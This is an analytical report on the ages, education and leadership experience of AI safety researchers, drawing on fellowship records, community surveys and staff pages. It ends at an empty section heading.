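# The Youth of the AI Safety Workforce and the Shortage of Senior Researchers

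## The AI safety field and what "senior" means in it

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including misuse by governments or criminals and the possibility that future systems will pursue aims their makers never wanted. The field is small and recent, with a little over a thousand people working in it full time in 2025, by rough counts. MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of that year and reported that people who hire in the field describe a shortage of senior researchers. Much of what is known about who works in the field comes from MATS's records.

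Whether that shortage is related to the age of the workforce depends on what "senior" means, which is hard to define without some idea of what the work is, who pays for it and how people get into it.

### What safety researchers do

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that dates in part from 2023, places technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. At the empirical end, people run experiments on existing AI models, which involves a lot of programming. At the theoretical end, where there are fewer jobs, they prove theorems and build mathematical frameworks about how future systems might behave.

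Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, gave a finer breakdown of his own program in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. About 27% of the program was evaluations, or tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, made up 26%. Oversight and control, which covers supervising models and limiting the damage one could do even if it were working against its operators, made up 18%. The rest was the theory of agents (12%), governance (10%) and security (9%). These shares reflect MATS as much as the field, since a committee of 20 to 40 established researchers and strategists helps choose the mentors, and other fellowships specialize in governance. Policy work probably makes up a larger share of the field.

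In any of these areas, a person may be a contributor, who carries out research, or a research lead, who proposes projects, sets direction and manages a team. 80,000 Hours makes this distinction and adds that leads do less programming and need more "research taste", the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. From here on, "senior researcher" means someone who can set a research direction and supervise others without close guidance. Research managers plan other people's research, coach them and remove obstacles, but need not set the research direction.

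### Where they work

The best-known employers are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. MATS found two kinds of safety job there. Research staff try out new ideas, while implementation staff build those ideas into products that must also stay useful, accurate and good at coding. The labs fill implementation jobs largely from engineers they already employ. These engineers may be well into their careers when they start on safety, and training programs will have no record of them.

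Nonprofits outside the labs include Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and METR, which measures what models can do. The British government runs the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Think tanks such as RAND and GovAI employ people to work on policy, and the number of start-ups is growing. Pay varies a good deal. Kidd guessed that a junior engineer at a frontier lab might make around $350,000 a year, compared with $170,000 or less for a research scientist at the nonprofit FAR.AI, though he thought METR paid more than $300,000 for most roles.

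Academics are harder to classify. Professors lead groups, teach and supervise doctoral students, but 80,000 Hours notes that much relevant academic work, such as research on backdoors in neural networks, isn't labelled as safety research. Whether these professors count as safety researchers depends on the definition, and the choice affects any estimate of the field's age because few professors are as young as 27.

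Finally, some researchers work independently on their own projects, supported by grants from funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). They often have no manager, and they aren't listed on any team page, so counts of the field based on organizations' websites miss them.

### The usual way in

There is no standard degree in AI safety. A typical newcomer takes an online course, most often one from BlueDot Impact, which covers the basic arguments and the main lines of research. MATS grew out of the course that later became BlueDot's. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the organizers picked about five people from that course for the MATS pilot, and that he was one of them.

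The next step is a fellowship, a funded program of a few months in which newcomers do safety research under a mentor. The mentor is a working researcher who sets and supervises the project. Each round of participants is called a cohort. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort at MATS, which made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every eighteen applicants. MATS requires no earlier safety experience and is open to anyone who will be 18 by the start date.

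MATS fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks. Each fellow meets with their mentor for at least an hour a week and usually has a weekly check-in with a research manager. Fellows traditionally write a research plan around the midpoint and present their results at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about three quarters of them go on to one, according to MATS (2026). Fellows in the extension are supposed to work much more independently. Those who complete both phases finish with nine to fifteen months of experience in the field.

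The last step is finding a job, which can be slow. MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, though Kidd explained that this includes people living on research grants. About five months after one group finished its extension in 2024, MATS found that 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 17% had no job yet and only 6% were at a technical safety organization. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had. The percentages fit a group of about eighteen people, so the 6% is probably one person, and such a small group may not be a good guide to later cohorts.

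Many people skip some or all of this. 80,000 Hours thinks strong software engineers can apply directly for contributor jobs, and other people come from a PhD or transfer within a lab. A person's entry age is their age when they start working on AI safety, whichever route they take.

### Four meanings of seniority

Judith and Owen are invented examples. Judith, 45, was a software engineer for 22 years and spent the last six managing a team of twelve at a payments company. She then took a fellowship and has worked on safety for ten months, always on projects that somebody else designed. Owen, 29, has worked only on safety research since he finished a mathematics degree at 22. For the past three years he has led a team of five and decided what it studies.

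| Measure | Judith | Owen | Who is more senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 45 | 29 | Judith |
| Career experience (years of professional or research work in any field) | about 23 years | 7 years | Judith |
| Field experience (years spent on AI safety itself) | 10 months | 7 years | Owen |
| Experience of leading research or an organization | none in research; 6 years managing engineers | 3 years | Owen, with an argument to be had |

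The disagreement is over what counts as leading. Judith has twice Owen's experience if running any team counts, but none if only choosing a research direction does. In practice, a person can have one of these abilities without the other. MATS sorts technical safety researchers into "connectors", who create new lines of research and often found organizations; "iterators", who push existing lines forward by experiment; and "amplifiers", who use their skill with people to make larger teams work. Judith could become a good amplifier fairly soon, once she knows the research well enough, but nobody would expect her to start a new line of research this year.

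Both have counterparts in real life. One MATS staff member previously spent ten years as an actuary, during which he scaled up an insurance pricing team. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, brought up Chris Olah and Neel Nanda as examples on Owen's side. They entered the field very young, did much to define it and are still quite young. Kidd added Buck Schlegeris and Evan Hubinger, who have no PhD but spent years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field. Long experience in the field seems able to substitute for a doctorate in at least a few remarkable cases, but these may be exceptions. 80,000 Hours reports that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, and Kidd thinks most of the prominent people who open up new lines of research first spent a long time in doctoral science.

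When employers say "senior", they mostly mean Owen's kind. MATS describes the people they look for as able to "set research agendas, and operate autonomously". Years of experience are only a rough proxy for that ability, since some people lead badly for a decade. But CVs and staff pages record years, while judgments of ability mostly stay in private references, so most of the available evidence on seniority is about years of experience.

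A person's age also puts an upper limit on the other three measures, but being older does not by itself raise them. Nobody aged 29 has twenty years of professional experience, but a 45-year-old can easily have no experience in the field. So if most of a workforce were under 35, few of its members would have worked for more than about fifteen years at anything. But a finding that few members have led research would not show how old they are, since a field made up of people like Judith would be middle-aged and still have hardly anyone to set its direction.

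### Medians, means and newcomers

Sources on age usually give a median, the age of the person in the middle when everyone lines up from youngest to oldest. The median suits this kind of population better than the mean, which a few much older people can raise. If nine fellows are aged 22, 23, 24, 25, 27, 28, 30, 34 and 57, their median age is 27 and their mean is 30, although six of them are younger than 30. Replacing the 57-year-old with a 35-year-old lowers the mean to 27.6 but leaves the median unchanged.

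Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median age of MATS fellows was 27 and that the distribution was roughly log-normal, with a long upper tail. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the ages form a bell curve, and the mean equals the median multiplied by *e* to the power σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of those logarithms. The mean is therefore always above the median, and a longer tail raises it further. With a median of 27 and a σ of 0.25, the mean is nearly 28.

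A median age does not show how many people are much older than the median. If MATS replaced a dozen 30-year-old fellows with a dozen 50-year-olds, its median age would not change. People with long careers are all in that older group, so finding out how many experienced people a field has requires counting them.

A separate problem is that a fellowship's figures describe people entering the field, not the whole workforce. Imagine that everyone enters at exactly 27, in equal numbers each year for ten years, and that nobody leaves. The newcomers' median stays at 27, but by the tenth year the workforce runs from 27 to 36 and its median is 31.5. The workforce median would be closer to 27 if recent cohorts were much larger than early ones, or if people tended to quit after a few years. Professors who turn to safety at 50 and lab engineers who switch teams at 40 raise it without ever passing through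 a fellowship. Owen would lower the workforce median, but he would not appear among a program's current fellows, and if its records included him at all, it would be as a mentor.

### The claims at issue

One claim about this workforce is that most safety researchers are under about 35. The claim means that the median age of all safety researchers, newcomers and veterans together, is below about 35. A median age of 27 among fellows is relevant evidence, but fellows are the group most likely to be young.

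The other claim is that few safety researchers have led research or organizations for long. A median is of little use here, because the typical worker in nearly any field leads nothing. The relevant measures are how many people have led and for how many years, and there is no agreed point at which "long" begins. Owen, at three years, is a borderline case. Whether Judith counts depends on whether six years of managing engineers at a payments company is the relevant kind of leadership.

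Nobody appears to have published a census of the field that records either age or leadership. The available evidence covers people who won a place in a training program, chose to answer a community survey, or are listed on an employer's website.

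## Ages and education in training programs

MATS appears to be the only AI safety program that has made its participants' ages public. Ryan Kidd told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the median age of MATS fellows was 27, that the youngest was 18, and that he thought the oldest in the last cohort was 55 or 60. About 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree and about 15% already had a PhD.

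Kidd gave these figures shortly before an application deadline, in answer to a question about whether people straight out of college have a chance in the field, so he had some reason to stress how wide the range was. He had little reason to misstate the median, and he helps run the program that holds the records. But he gave round numbers and did not say whether the median covers one cohort or all of them.

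The log-normal distribution he described peaks at the median multiplied by *e* to the power −σ², so with a median of 27 and a σ of 0.25, the most common age is about 25. The pure curve can't be quite right, though, because it would put about 5% of fellows under 18 and only about one in 450 over 55, or one person in every four or five cohorts of 100. The real distribution probably rises more steeply on the young side and stretches further on the old side, with fellows concentrated between about 21 and 30 and thinly spread through their thirties, forties and fifties.

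A log-normal curve fits Kidd's numbers better if it starts at age 16 and its spread is set so that 1% of fellows are over 55. This curve peaks at about 24 and puts about 16% of fellows over 35 and 7% or 8% over 40, compared with 15% and 6% for the pure curve. A cohort of 100 might therefore include around 15 people over 35, though that estimate is based only on the median, youngest and oldest ages.

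### Degrees as a clue to career stage

Degrees are a rough guide to career stage and a weaker one to age. Someone with a PhD is rarely younger than about 26. Most fellows without a bachelor's degree are students, but Kidd mentioned that some may never have applied to a university. The remaining 65% or so of his fellows have a bachelor's or master's degree, and that group can include both a 23-year-old graduate and a 45-year-old engineer.

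MATS gave more detail about an earlier cohort, the 63 fellows of winter 2023–24. It reported that 48% were studying for a degree at the time, 10% had a PhD, and 28% either had a PhD or were in a PhD program.

Some of these fellows had probably begun safety research before the program. MATS asked them what they would most likely have done that winter if the program hadn't existed. About 24% would have done independent alignment research (which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) without a mentor, and 13% would have done it with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside the field, and 13% would have taken classes. So more than a third expected to do safety research anyway. Those who had already started were older at the fellowship than when they entered the field.

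A 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programs gives the highest share of finished doctorates. Of the 72 who responded, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. They responded between several months and more than two years after their fellowships, and some had finished degrees in the meantime, so the survey doesn't show that early cohorts arrived with more PhDs than later ones.

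### The applicants, and a column that doesn't add up

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives no ages for applicants, but it has a table of their education. The table covers five cohorts, from 6.0 in summer 2024 to 10.0 in summer 2026. The last column below is the sum of the four education columns.

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Sum |
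|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The table comes from MATS (2026), a website of 31 analyses whose cover page is dated 10 May 2026 but names no author or publisher. Whoever made it had access to five cohorts of applications, mentors' evaluations of fellows and an alumni survey, and wrote it to help design the selection process for autumn 2026, so it is almost certainly the work of MATS staff or someone they hired. It reads like an internal working document, and some of its phrases suggest that an AI coding assistant did part of the work. The raw data are better than anything else available, but the conclusions need checking against the numbers.

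The writer concludes that the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree has grown across cohorts and that the doctoral share has "shrunk modestly", but the table shows the bachelor's share falling from 44% to 35%. It grows, to 47%, only if the quarter of cohort 10.0 with missing data is excluded. The doctoral share rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then drops to 8% in one round, which isn't modest. With the missing data excluded, it drops to 11%, still a fall of 17 points.

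About 550 people, a quarter of the total, are missing from the table, probably because it excludes applicants with no recorded education level, according to the notes.

The apparent fall in doctoral applicants may not be real. The pool grew by 71% between MATS 9.0 and 10.0, and an influx of undergraduates would dilute the doctoral share. But about 363 doctoral applicants applied to 9.0 (28% of 1,296), and if the same number had applied to 10.0, their share would have fallen only to 16%. For it to reach 8%, their number had to halve, to about 177, while the number of other applicants rose sharply. That would be surprising, because Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had just begun to advertise and had sponsored NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference attended by many PhD students.

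A change in how MATS recorded the answers is much more likely. Up to cohort 9.0, MATS seems to have filed applicants under the degree they held or were studying for. Only 2% appear under "no college", yet a fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree, so most undergraduates must be in the bachelor's column. If the form for 10.0 recorded only finished degrees, PhD students would move to the master's or bachelor's column, leaving only people with a completed PhD under "doctoral". Undergraduates would have no degree to enter, and many would be recorded as blank. This would explain both the 8% and the missing quarter, and the drop is about the size of the gap between the two ways of counting doctorates in winter 2023–24. Alternatively, many PhD students' answers may have gone missing, since adding 20 of the missing 25 points to the 8% gives 28%.

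There is other evidence that the forms changed. For gender and race, MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* uses one set of columns for cohort 7.0, another for 8.0 and 9.0, and a third for 10.0. The cover page also lists a form error in 10.0 that swapped two panels of questions, and a software bug that was caught before it left some columns empty. This does not prove that the education question changed, but the 10.0 column should not count as evidence of a younger or less qualified pool.

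The data for MATS cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 look consistent with each other. From the summer of 2024 to the winter of 2025–26, the share of applicants who had or were working toward a doctorate rose by eight percentage points, and the share at bachelor's level fell by nine. If anything, applicants were further along in their education by the end of that period.

That describes applicants, and only about one in eighteen receives an offer, so selection could easily change the mix. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, about three quarters of the applicants for cohort 10.0 chose the empirical track. Research skills make up half of the score that decides who goes forward on that track, which should favor people who have already done research. But many fellows are undergraduates. No source gives the education of applicants and fellows for the same cohort under the same definitions,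 so the size of the effect of selection is unknown.

### What other programs publish

The best figures outside MATS come from ARENA, a course in London that teaches the machine-learning skills used in safety research in about five weeks. For its fourth round, in autumn 2024, ARENA chose 33 participants from about 350 applicants. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 55%, a master's for 34% and a PhD for 13% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The organizers describe the four people in the PhD group in one place as having a doctorate and in another as having or pursuing one. Ten participants had worked as software engineers for more than four years. If they graduated at 22, they were at least 26, so nearly a third of the class was probably near or above the median age of MATS fellows.

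Two rounds later, in 2025, ARENA had 27 participants. Seven held or were pursuing doctorates, six had more than a year's experience as software engineers, and four were undergraduates, up from one in the previous round. At most six of the 27 (22%) could have had four years of experience, compared with ten of 33 (30%) in 2024. ARENA's participants may be getting younger, but the classes are so small that a few people account for these differences.

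Anthropic researchers mentor fellows in the company's own Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic said it aimed the first call, for a cohort starting in March 2025, at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety, though people at any career stage could apply. That makes it the most likely of these programs to have an older intake. A later call told applicants that they did not need a PhD. Anthropic does not appear to have published its fellows' ages or degrees, so outsiders cannot tell whether it recruited the mid-career people it wanted.

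| Program and round | Date | People | Who the figures cover | Age | Education or career stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, in The Cognitive Revolution | January 2026 | not stated | Fellows | Median 27, range 18 to about 55–60 | About 20% without a bachelor's, about 15% with a PhD |
| MATS, fifth program | Winter 2023–24 | 63 | Fellows | None | 10% with a PhD, 28% including PhD students |
| MATS, first four programs | Survey in 2024 | 72 | Alumni who replied | None | 40% bachelor's, 40% master's, 20% PhD |
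| MATS, cohort 9.0 | Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | Applicants | None | 28% doctoral, probably including students |
| ARENA 4.0 | Autumn 2024 | 33 | Participants | None | 13% PhD; 10 people with over four years as engineers |
| ARENA 6.0 | 2025 | 27 | Participants | None | 7 with or pursuing a doctorate; 4 undergraduates |
| Anthropic Fellows | From March 2025 | not stated | No figures | None | First call aimed at mid-career professionals |

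Seven other programs appear to publish neither their participants' ages nor their degrees: Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley safety office Constellation; the research programs LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA, SPAR and AI Safety Camp; and BlueDot Impact. The missing data matter most for BlueDot, because many newcomers start there and its students could be quite different from the few who later win a fellowship.

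Even if all of these groups published figures, adding them together could count the same person two or three times, because Kidd advises people to do other programs before applying to MATS.

### From fellows to the workforce

How much fellows' ages reveal about the field depends partly on how many of them stay in it. Kidd puts the share at 80% of 446 fellows, or about 357 people, some of them independent researchers on grants from funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund. This excludes another 200 or 300 people who took only training courses that MATS helped to run.

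In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The total, 78%, is very close to Kidd's 80%, but more than a third of those people had no employer. Only 46% of alumni answered, so the true share in the field could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the rest were doing. People who have left a field are usually less likely to answer its surveys, so the true share was probably below 78%.

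A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is inconclusive. It drew 123 replies, and the same anonymous analyst tabulated 106 of them. In the table MATS gives, about 95% of these alumni were at a safety organization and about 81% were at a frontier lab, including all eighteen from the most recent group. The text beside the table gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for safety organizations. The 81% figure is hard to believe and probably comes from a coding error. The analyst warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni.

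Even so, MATS alumni could be a large part of the field. Kidd's figure of 357 alumni is almost a third of the roughly 1,100 full-time workers. This overstates their share, because his figure includes independent researchers and counts of the field mostly miss them. If the 2024 split between employed and independent alumni still held, about 225 would be employed, or a fifth of the field.

For most researchers in a field of 1,100 to be under 35, more than 550 people have to be younger than that. If four in five MATS alumni are still under 35, which is about what one would expect if they started at a median age of 27 and have aged by a couple of years, they would supply about 285 of those people on the generous count and 180 on the strict one. The claim that most safety researchers are under 35 would then hold if more than about 36% of everyone else in the field was under 35 on the generous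 count, or about 42% on the strict one.

That is possible, but it would take a lot of older people. The remainder includes some alumni of other programs, who are probably young too. The most important group to find out about is people whom labs hire directly or move to safety work from other teams.

Fellowship records cover only applicants, so they miss people who enter AI safety by other routes. Some of these people are young, such as a researcher who joins a lab straight from a PhD at 29. But engineers who transfer into the field are likely to be older than fellows on average, so leaving them out probably makes the field look younger than it is. The size of this effect depends on how many engineers transfer and at what age.

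Anthropic says that more than 35% of its past fellows went on to work there full time on AI safety. Without the cohort sizes or the fellows' ages, this figure doesn't show what share of Anthropic's safety staff came through the program, or whether they are younger than the rest.

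## Ages in community surveys

There is no census of the field, so people usually estimate the ages of the rest of the workforce roughly from surveys of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Reducing the risks of advanced AI is one of its main causes, and many safety researchers came to the field through EA. The movement's survey has asked respondents their age since 2014.

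The EA Survey measures the age of one pool from which AI safety recruits, not of the field as a whole. Most people in EA do not work on AI safety. They may give part of their salary to malaria charities, campaign for farmed animals or still be choosing a career. In the 2024 survey, 18.5% of respondents named research as their main way of doing good, fewer than 400 people across all causes. The survey also misses safety researchers unconnected to the movement.

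### The EA Survey, 2014 to 2024

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, runs the survey. In ten years the median age of its respondents rose by six years.

| Year | Mean age | Median age |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27.4 | 25 |
| 2015 | 28.4 | 26 |
| 2017 | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2018 | 31.0 | 28 |
| 2019 | 30.7 | 28 |
| 2020 | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2022 | 30.6 | 29 |
| 2024 | 32.4 | 31 |

The 2024 edition, with 2,078 respondents, appears to be the latest with public results on age.

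If nobody had joined or left since 2014, the median would have risen by ten years, to 35. It rose more slowly because newcomers were younger than existing members. Suppose a group has 100 members with a mean age of 30. A year later, their mean age is 31. If 13 newcomers with a mean age of 26.7 have joined by then, the mean for the whole group is 30.5, a rise of half a year, which is about as fast as the mean rose in the table. With 30 newcomers, the mean would not have risen at all. (The numbers of newcomers are made up, since nobody knows how many people join or leave EA each year.) A field that recruits young people fast enough can therefore keep the same average age indefinitely.

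Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 82% of respondents were 34 or younger, with numbers dropping sharply from about age 35. The least engaged respondents were considerably older than the rest, so the organization speculated that older members are more likely to drift away.

The median age rose by two years between 2022 and 2024, as it would if hardly anyone new had joined. Recruitment may have slowed, since undergraduates made up only 9.4% of the 2024 sample, well below their share in 2020. But about 40% fewer people responded than in 2022, so part of the rise could come from a change in who responded.

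Respondents in 2024 first became involved in EA at a median age of 24 and a mean of 26.7. Someone can discover the movement at 24 and start safety work at 27, or never, so these figures don't measure age at entry into safety work. They are consistent with the median age of 27 among MATS fellows but don't explain it. Recent joiners were about 28 on average when they joined EA, compared with about 25 for the earliest joiners. The movement may have begun to attract older people, or older recruits may have left sooner, which would lower the average joining age among the early members who remain.

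David Moss of Rethink Priorities disputed the common explanation that student groups are the reason the movement is young. In a comment on the forum post *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?*, he said that university groups account for only a small minority of recruitment. The post's author had walked around an EA conference in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2025 and guessed that the average age was in the mid-20s. But according to another commenter, respondents to the feedback survey had a mean age of 30 and a median of 29.

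Rethink Priorities doesn't seem to have published ages for the respondents who work on AI, but its *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that highly engaged members rate AI risk as a higher priority than less engaged members do. If the least engaged are still the oldest, the people who most prioritize AI safety are probably a little younger than the movement as a whole. The gap may be small, though, because the same analysis found that demographics had only a limited effect on which causes people favored. Favoring a cause is also very different from working on it.

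### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed safety researchers through a Google Form on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. It offered to give $40 to a safety organization for every eligible response. About 125 alignment researchers took part, as Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Most of the form covered personality, moral values and opinions about the field. About 250 people who were not doing technical alignment work filled in a similar form that the company posted on the EA Forum.

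On age, the write-up reports only that most of the alignment researchers were under 30, while most of the EA members were over 30. It gives no median, and "most" could mean 51% or 80%. Still, the company ran both surveys at the same time and in nearly the same way, so some biases should cancel out when the two are compared. This comparison is the best evidence that the EA Survey overstates the age of safety researchers, at least of those who read LessWrong.

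The respondents were also new to the work. About 75% had done it for more than a year but only about 40% for two years or more, so the median respondent had between one and two years of experience. Even so, 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organization.

One reader who had given up on the form halfway through argued in the comments that the sample was more junior than the field. The commenter wrote that busy people would skip the form because it was long, had uninteresting required questions, and came from a company few researchers had heard of. The commenter expected those who finished to value their time less and be less involved, often without full-time jobs in the field, and the organizations they led to be young and informal. The commenter described all this as speculation from memory.

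AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and that three quarters had been doing it for more than a year. It listed about two dozen organizations with at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR. It also noted that a $40 donation for 15 minutes' work comes to $160 an hour, roughly the pay of someone earning $330,000 a year.

The reply shows that the respondents were real alignment researchers, which the commenter had not really denied, but it is much weaker evidence that they were typical. One person from Anthropic is enough to put Anthropic on the list. A junior researcher can have funding and a year's experience, and a sample in which nearly one person in five helps to lead an organization must include many very small organizations. The donations also hint that the sample leaned junior. AE Studio gave $3,720 on behalf of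 the alignment researchers, in 93 donations, and 63 of the 93 respondents chose a training program, either AI Safety Camp or MATS. They may simply have thought these were good causes, but it would not be surprising if many had recently been through one of the programs.

So the commenter was probably right about the direction of the bias. Whether it is large enough to matter depends on the claim. Suppose 60% of respondents were under 30, and researchers under 30 were twice as likely to reply as older ones. Then only about 43% of the people the survey was meant to represent would be under 30, which is not a majority. The claim that most safety researchers are under 35 is less sensitive to this bias. If three quarters of respondents were under 35, the true share would be below half only if researchers under 35 were more than three times as likely to reply as older ones. That would be a large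 difference among people who all saw the same post, but it is much more plausible if many older researchers never saw it.

### Overlapping communities

Volunteers on LessWrong have been surveying its readers for longer than EA members have been surveyed. The readers' mean age stayed at 27 from 2009 to 2014, so new readers must have been replacing older ones about fast enough to offset the aging of the rest. *2022 Survey Results* reports a mean of 30.1 and a median of 28, with 56% of respondents under 30. In the 2024 survey the mean was 32 and the median 31, though only 274 people gave their age.

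EA and LessWrong thus had the same median age in the same year, but this is weak confirmation because the two groups share many members and both surveys reach people mainly through the communities' own websites and mailing lists. Every set of figures so far could include the same 28-year-old who reads LessWrong, goes to EA conferences and has done a fellowship, and miss a 45-year-old engineer on a lab's safety team who does none of these things. More surveys of the same communities would not reduce this error.

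The organizers also cannot correct this problem by weighting the answers, which means giving more influence to groups with too few respondents, because nobody knows the true make-up of the EA population. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, a technical companion to the survey, warns that many people do not respond and that response rates probably differ between groups.

Age estimates also depend on which community is surveyed. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose readers overlap with LessWrong's, runs a much larger survey. *the general social survey and the acx survey* reports a mean age of 37.6 and a median of 40 for its 2025 respondents. The median is suspect, because in a population with a long upper tail it should be lower than the mean. The likely reason is that ages were rounded to protect privacy. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* explains that the public data leave out or group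 some answers, and the 2024 file rounded ages to the nearest ten years. If the 2025 file did the same, everyone from about 35 to 44 was recorded as 40. Rounding should affect the mean much less, and the mean is more than five years above LessWrong's. Using this readership as a proxy for safety researchers would therefore suggest that the field is approaching middle age.

### Recent surveys that asked about experience

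The newest survey of researchers in the area, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), did not collect ages. It covered 93 people who work on AI safety or AI ethics. They were recruited mainly from attendees of the 2026 meeting of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, rather than through EA or LessWrong, so the sample should share fewer of the biases above.

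Respondents had a mean of 4.4 years' experience and a median of four. A third had one or two years, and only six people had ten or more. The mean works out to 4.4 only if those six are counted as having exactly ten years each, so it is slightly too low. More importantly, Bo and colleagues present the years as experience in AI safety and ethics, but the question asked about research "on AI or AI-related topics". Someone who spent six years on computer vision and one on safety could fairly have answered seven, so respondents probably have less experience in the field than the table suggests.

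The sample probably leans toward established people in one respect, because the team approached conference attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior position. Even so, 29% were students. Only seven of the 93 respondents worked in industry, so the survey provides almost no information about frontier labs. Readers also can't infer anyone's age from four years' experience.

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rank research priorities in AI reliability and security. Its respondents had more experience, most often five to ten years in their main area of expertise, followed by three to five. Those areas were mostly machine learning and computer science, so the figures are closer to career experience than to experience in AI safety. About half the respondents were academics.

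### Machine learning researchers in general

Many safety researchers come from machine learning, where researchers are also young. In February and March 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Hardly any worked on the long-term safety of AI, so they make a reasonable comparison group. Their ages ranged from 19 to 56, with a median of 30 and a mean of 31.4.

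These ages are estimates, because the interviewees were not asked how old they were. Each is the number of years since the person finished a first degree, plus 22, so a student due to graduate in three years is counted as 19. Anyone who finished at 25 is counted as three years too young. This may have happened fairly often, since only 27 of the 97 interviewees took their first degree in the United States, where 22 is a typical age to finish, and graduates in countries such as Germany and Israel are often older. The true median was therefore probably a little above 30. The sample also included many people early in their research careers, with 38 doctoral students and only three full professors.

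A newer, larger survey with actual ages supports this picture. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2022 (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). About 9% were 25 or younger, 59.5% were 26 to 35, 20.5% were 36 to 45, and 11% were older. So roughly 68% were 35 or under, and the median age was about 33 if ages were spread evenly within the largest band.

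Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part, but they had less reason to do so out of enthusiasm for a cause, because the emails said only that the survey concerned AI and respondents received a $50 voucher. The sample may be a little too old, because it left out anyone who had first published after 2022. About 11% of the emails also bounced, probably most often those sent to students who had graduated and lost their university addresses. However, people who publish at conferences include many doctoral students and few of the experienced engineers who build AI products without publishing, which could make the sample too young.

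Even if most safety researchers were under 35, they would therefore not be unusual among AI researchers. If AE Studio's respondents were typical of the safety field, its median age would be perhaps three to six years lower than that of machine learning. The gap would be smaller if those respondents were as junior as the commenter thought. A difference in the share of older researchers could matter more for the supply of supervisors. Nearly a third of the researchers who answered Dreksler and colleagues' survey were over 35, and one in nine was over 45. None of the surveys of safety researchers gives the matching figures.

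## Age and leadership experience on the staff of safety organizations

Employers could answer the questions about age that surveys leave open, but there appears to be no published census of staff ages at AI safety organizations. METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, three of the best-known independent organizations, don't seem to publish even an average age. The public record consists of staff pages, a few official claims about experience, and news reports about individuals. It is incomplete, but it can include people whom fellowship records and community surveys miss.

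### Staff pages

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, is a typical case. On its team page, it claims "extensive prior experience" in model evaluations, AI policy and machine learning, but doesn't say who has this experience or how many years it covers. Many of its technical employees have the title "member of technical staff", which an employer can give to a new graduate or to someone with twenty years of experience, so readers can't use the titles to count senior researchers.

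The MATS staff page has much more detail. At least nine people there mention ten or more years in another line of work, including a former American diplomat, a software developer with 18 years' experience and a researcher who spent 12 years at Google. Five of the nine are or have been research managers. The former Google researcher came to AI safety in early 2024. Another research manager moved over in 2025 after seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. These careers resemble Judith's.

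So some safety organizations employ a number of people in mid-career. This is weaker evidence about researchers, because a decade of managing people is directly useful to a research manager. MATS also gives responsibility to people early in their careers. The head of its program team, which selects the fellows and mentors, finished his bachelor's degree in 2020.

At the UK AI Security Institute, most of the technical staff must be fairly new to the organization. The government department that houses it had one AI researcher in June 2023. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave a figure of over 30 technical researchers by the following May, and the AI Security Institute now claims more than 100 technical staff. Even if nobody left, about two thirds of them have joined since May 2024. (The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)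 gives roughly 100 employees in all, so the technical total may be a little smaller.)

Staff who are new to the institute are not necessarily young. The staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, where some could have worked for decades. Some told the newspaper that they saw the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that the institute may not keep all of its experienced people for long.

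### Adding up years of experience

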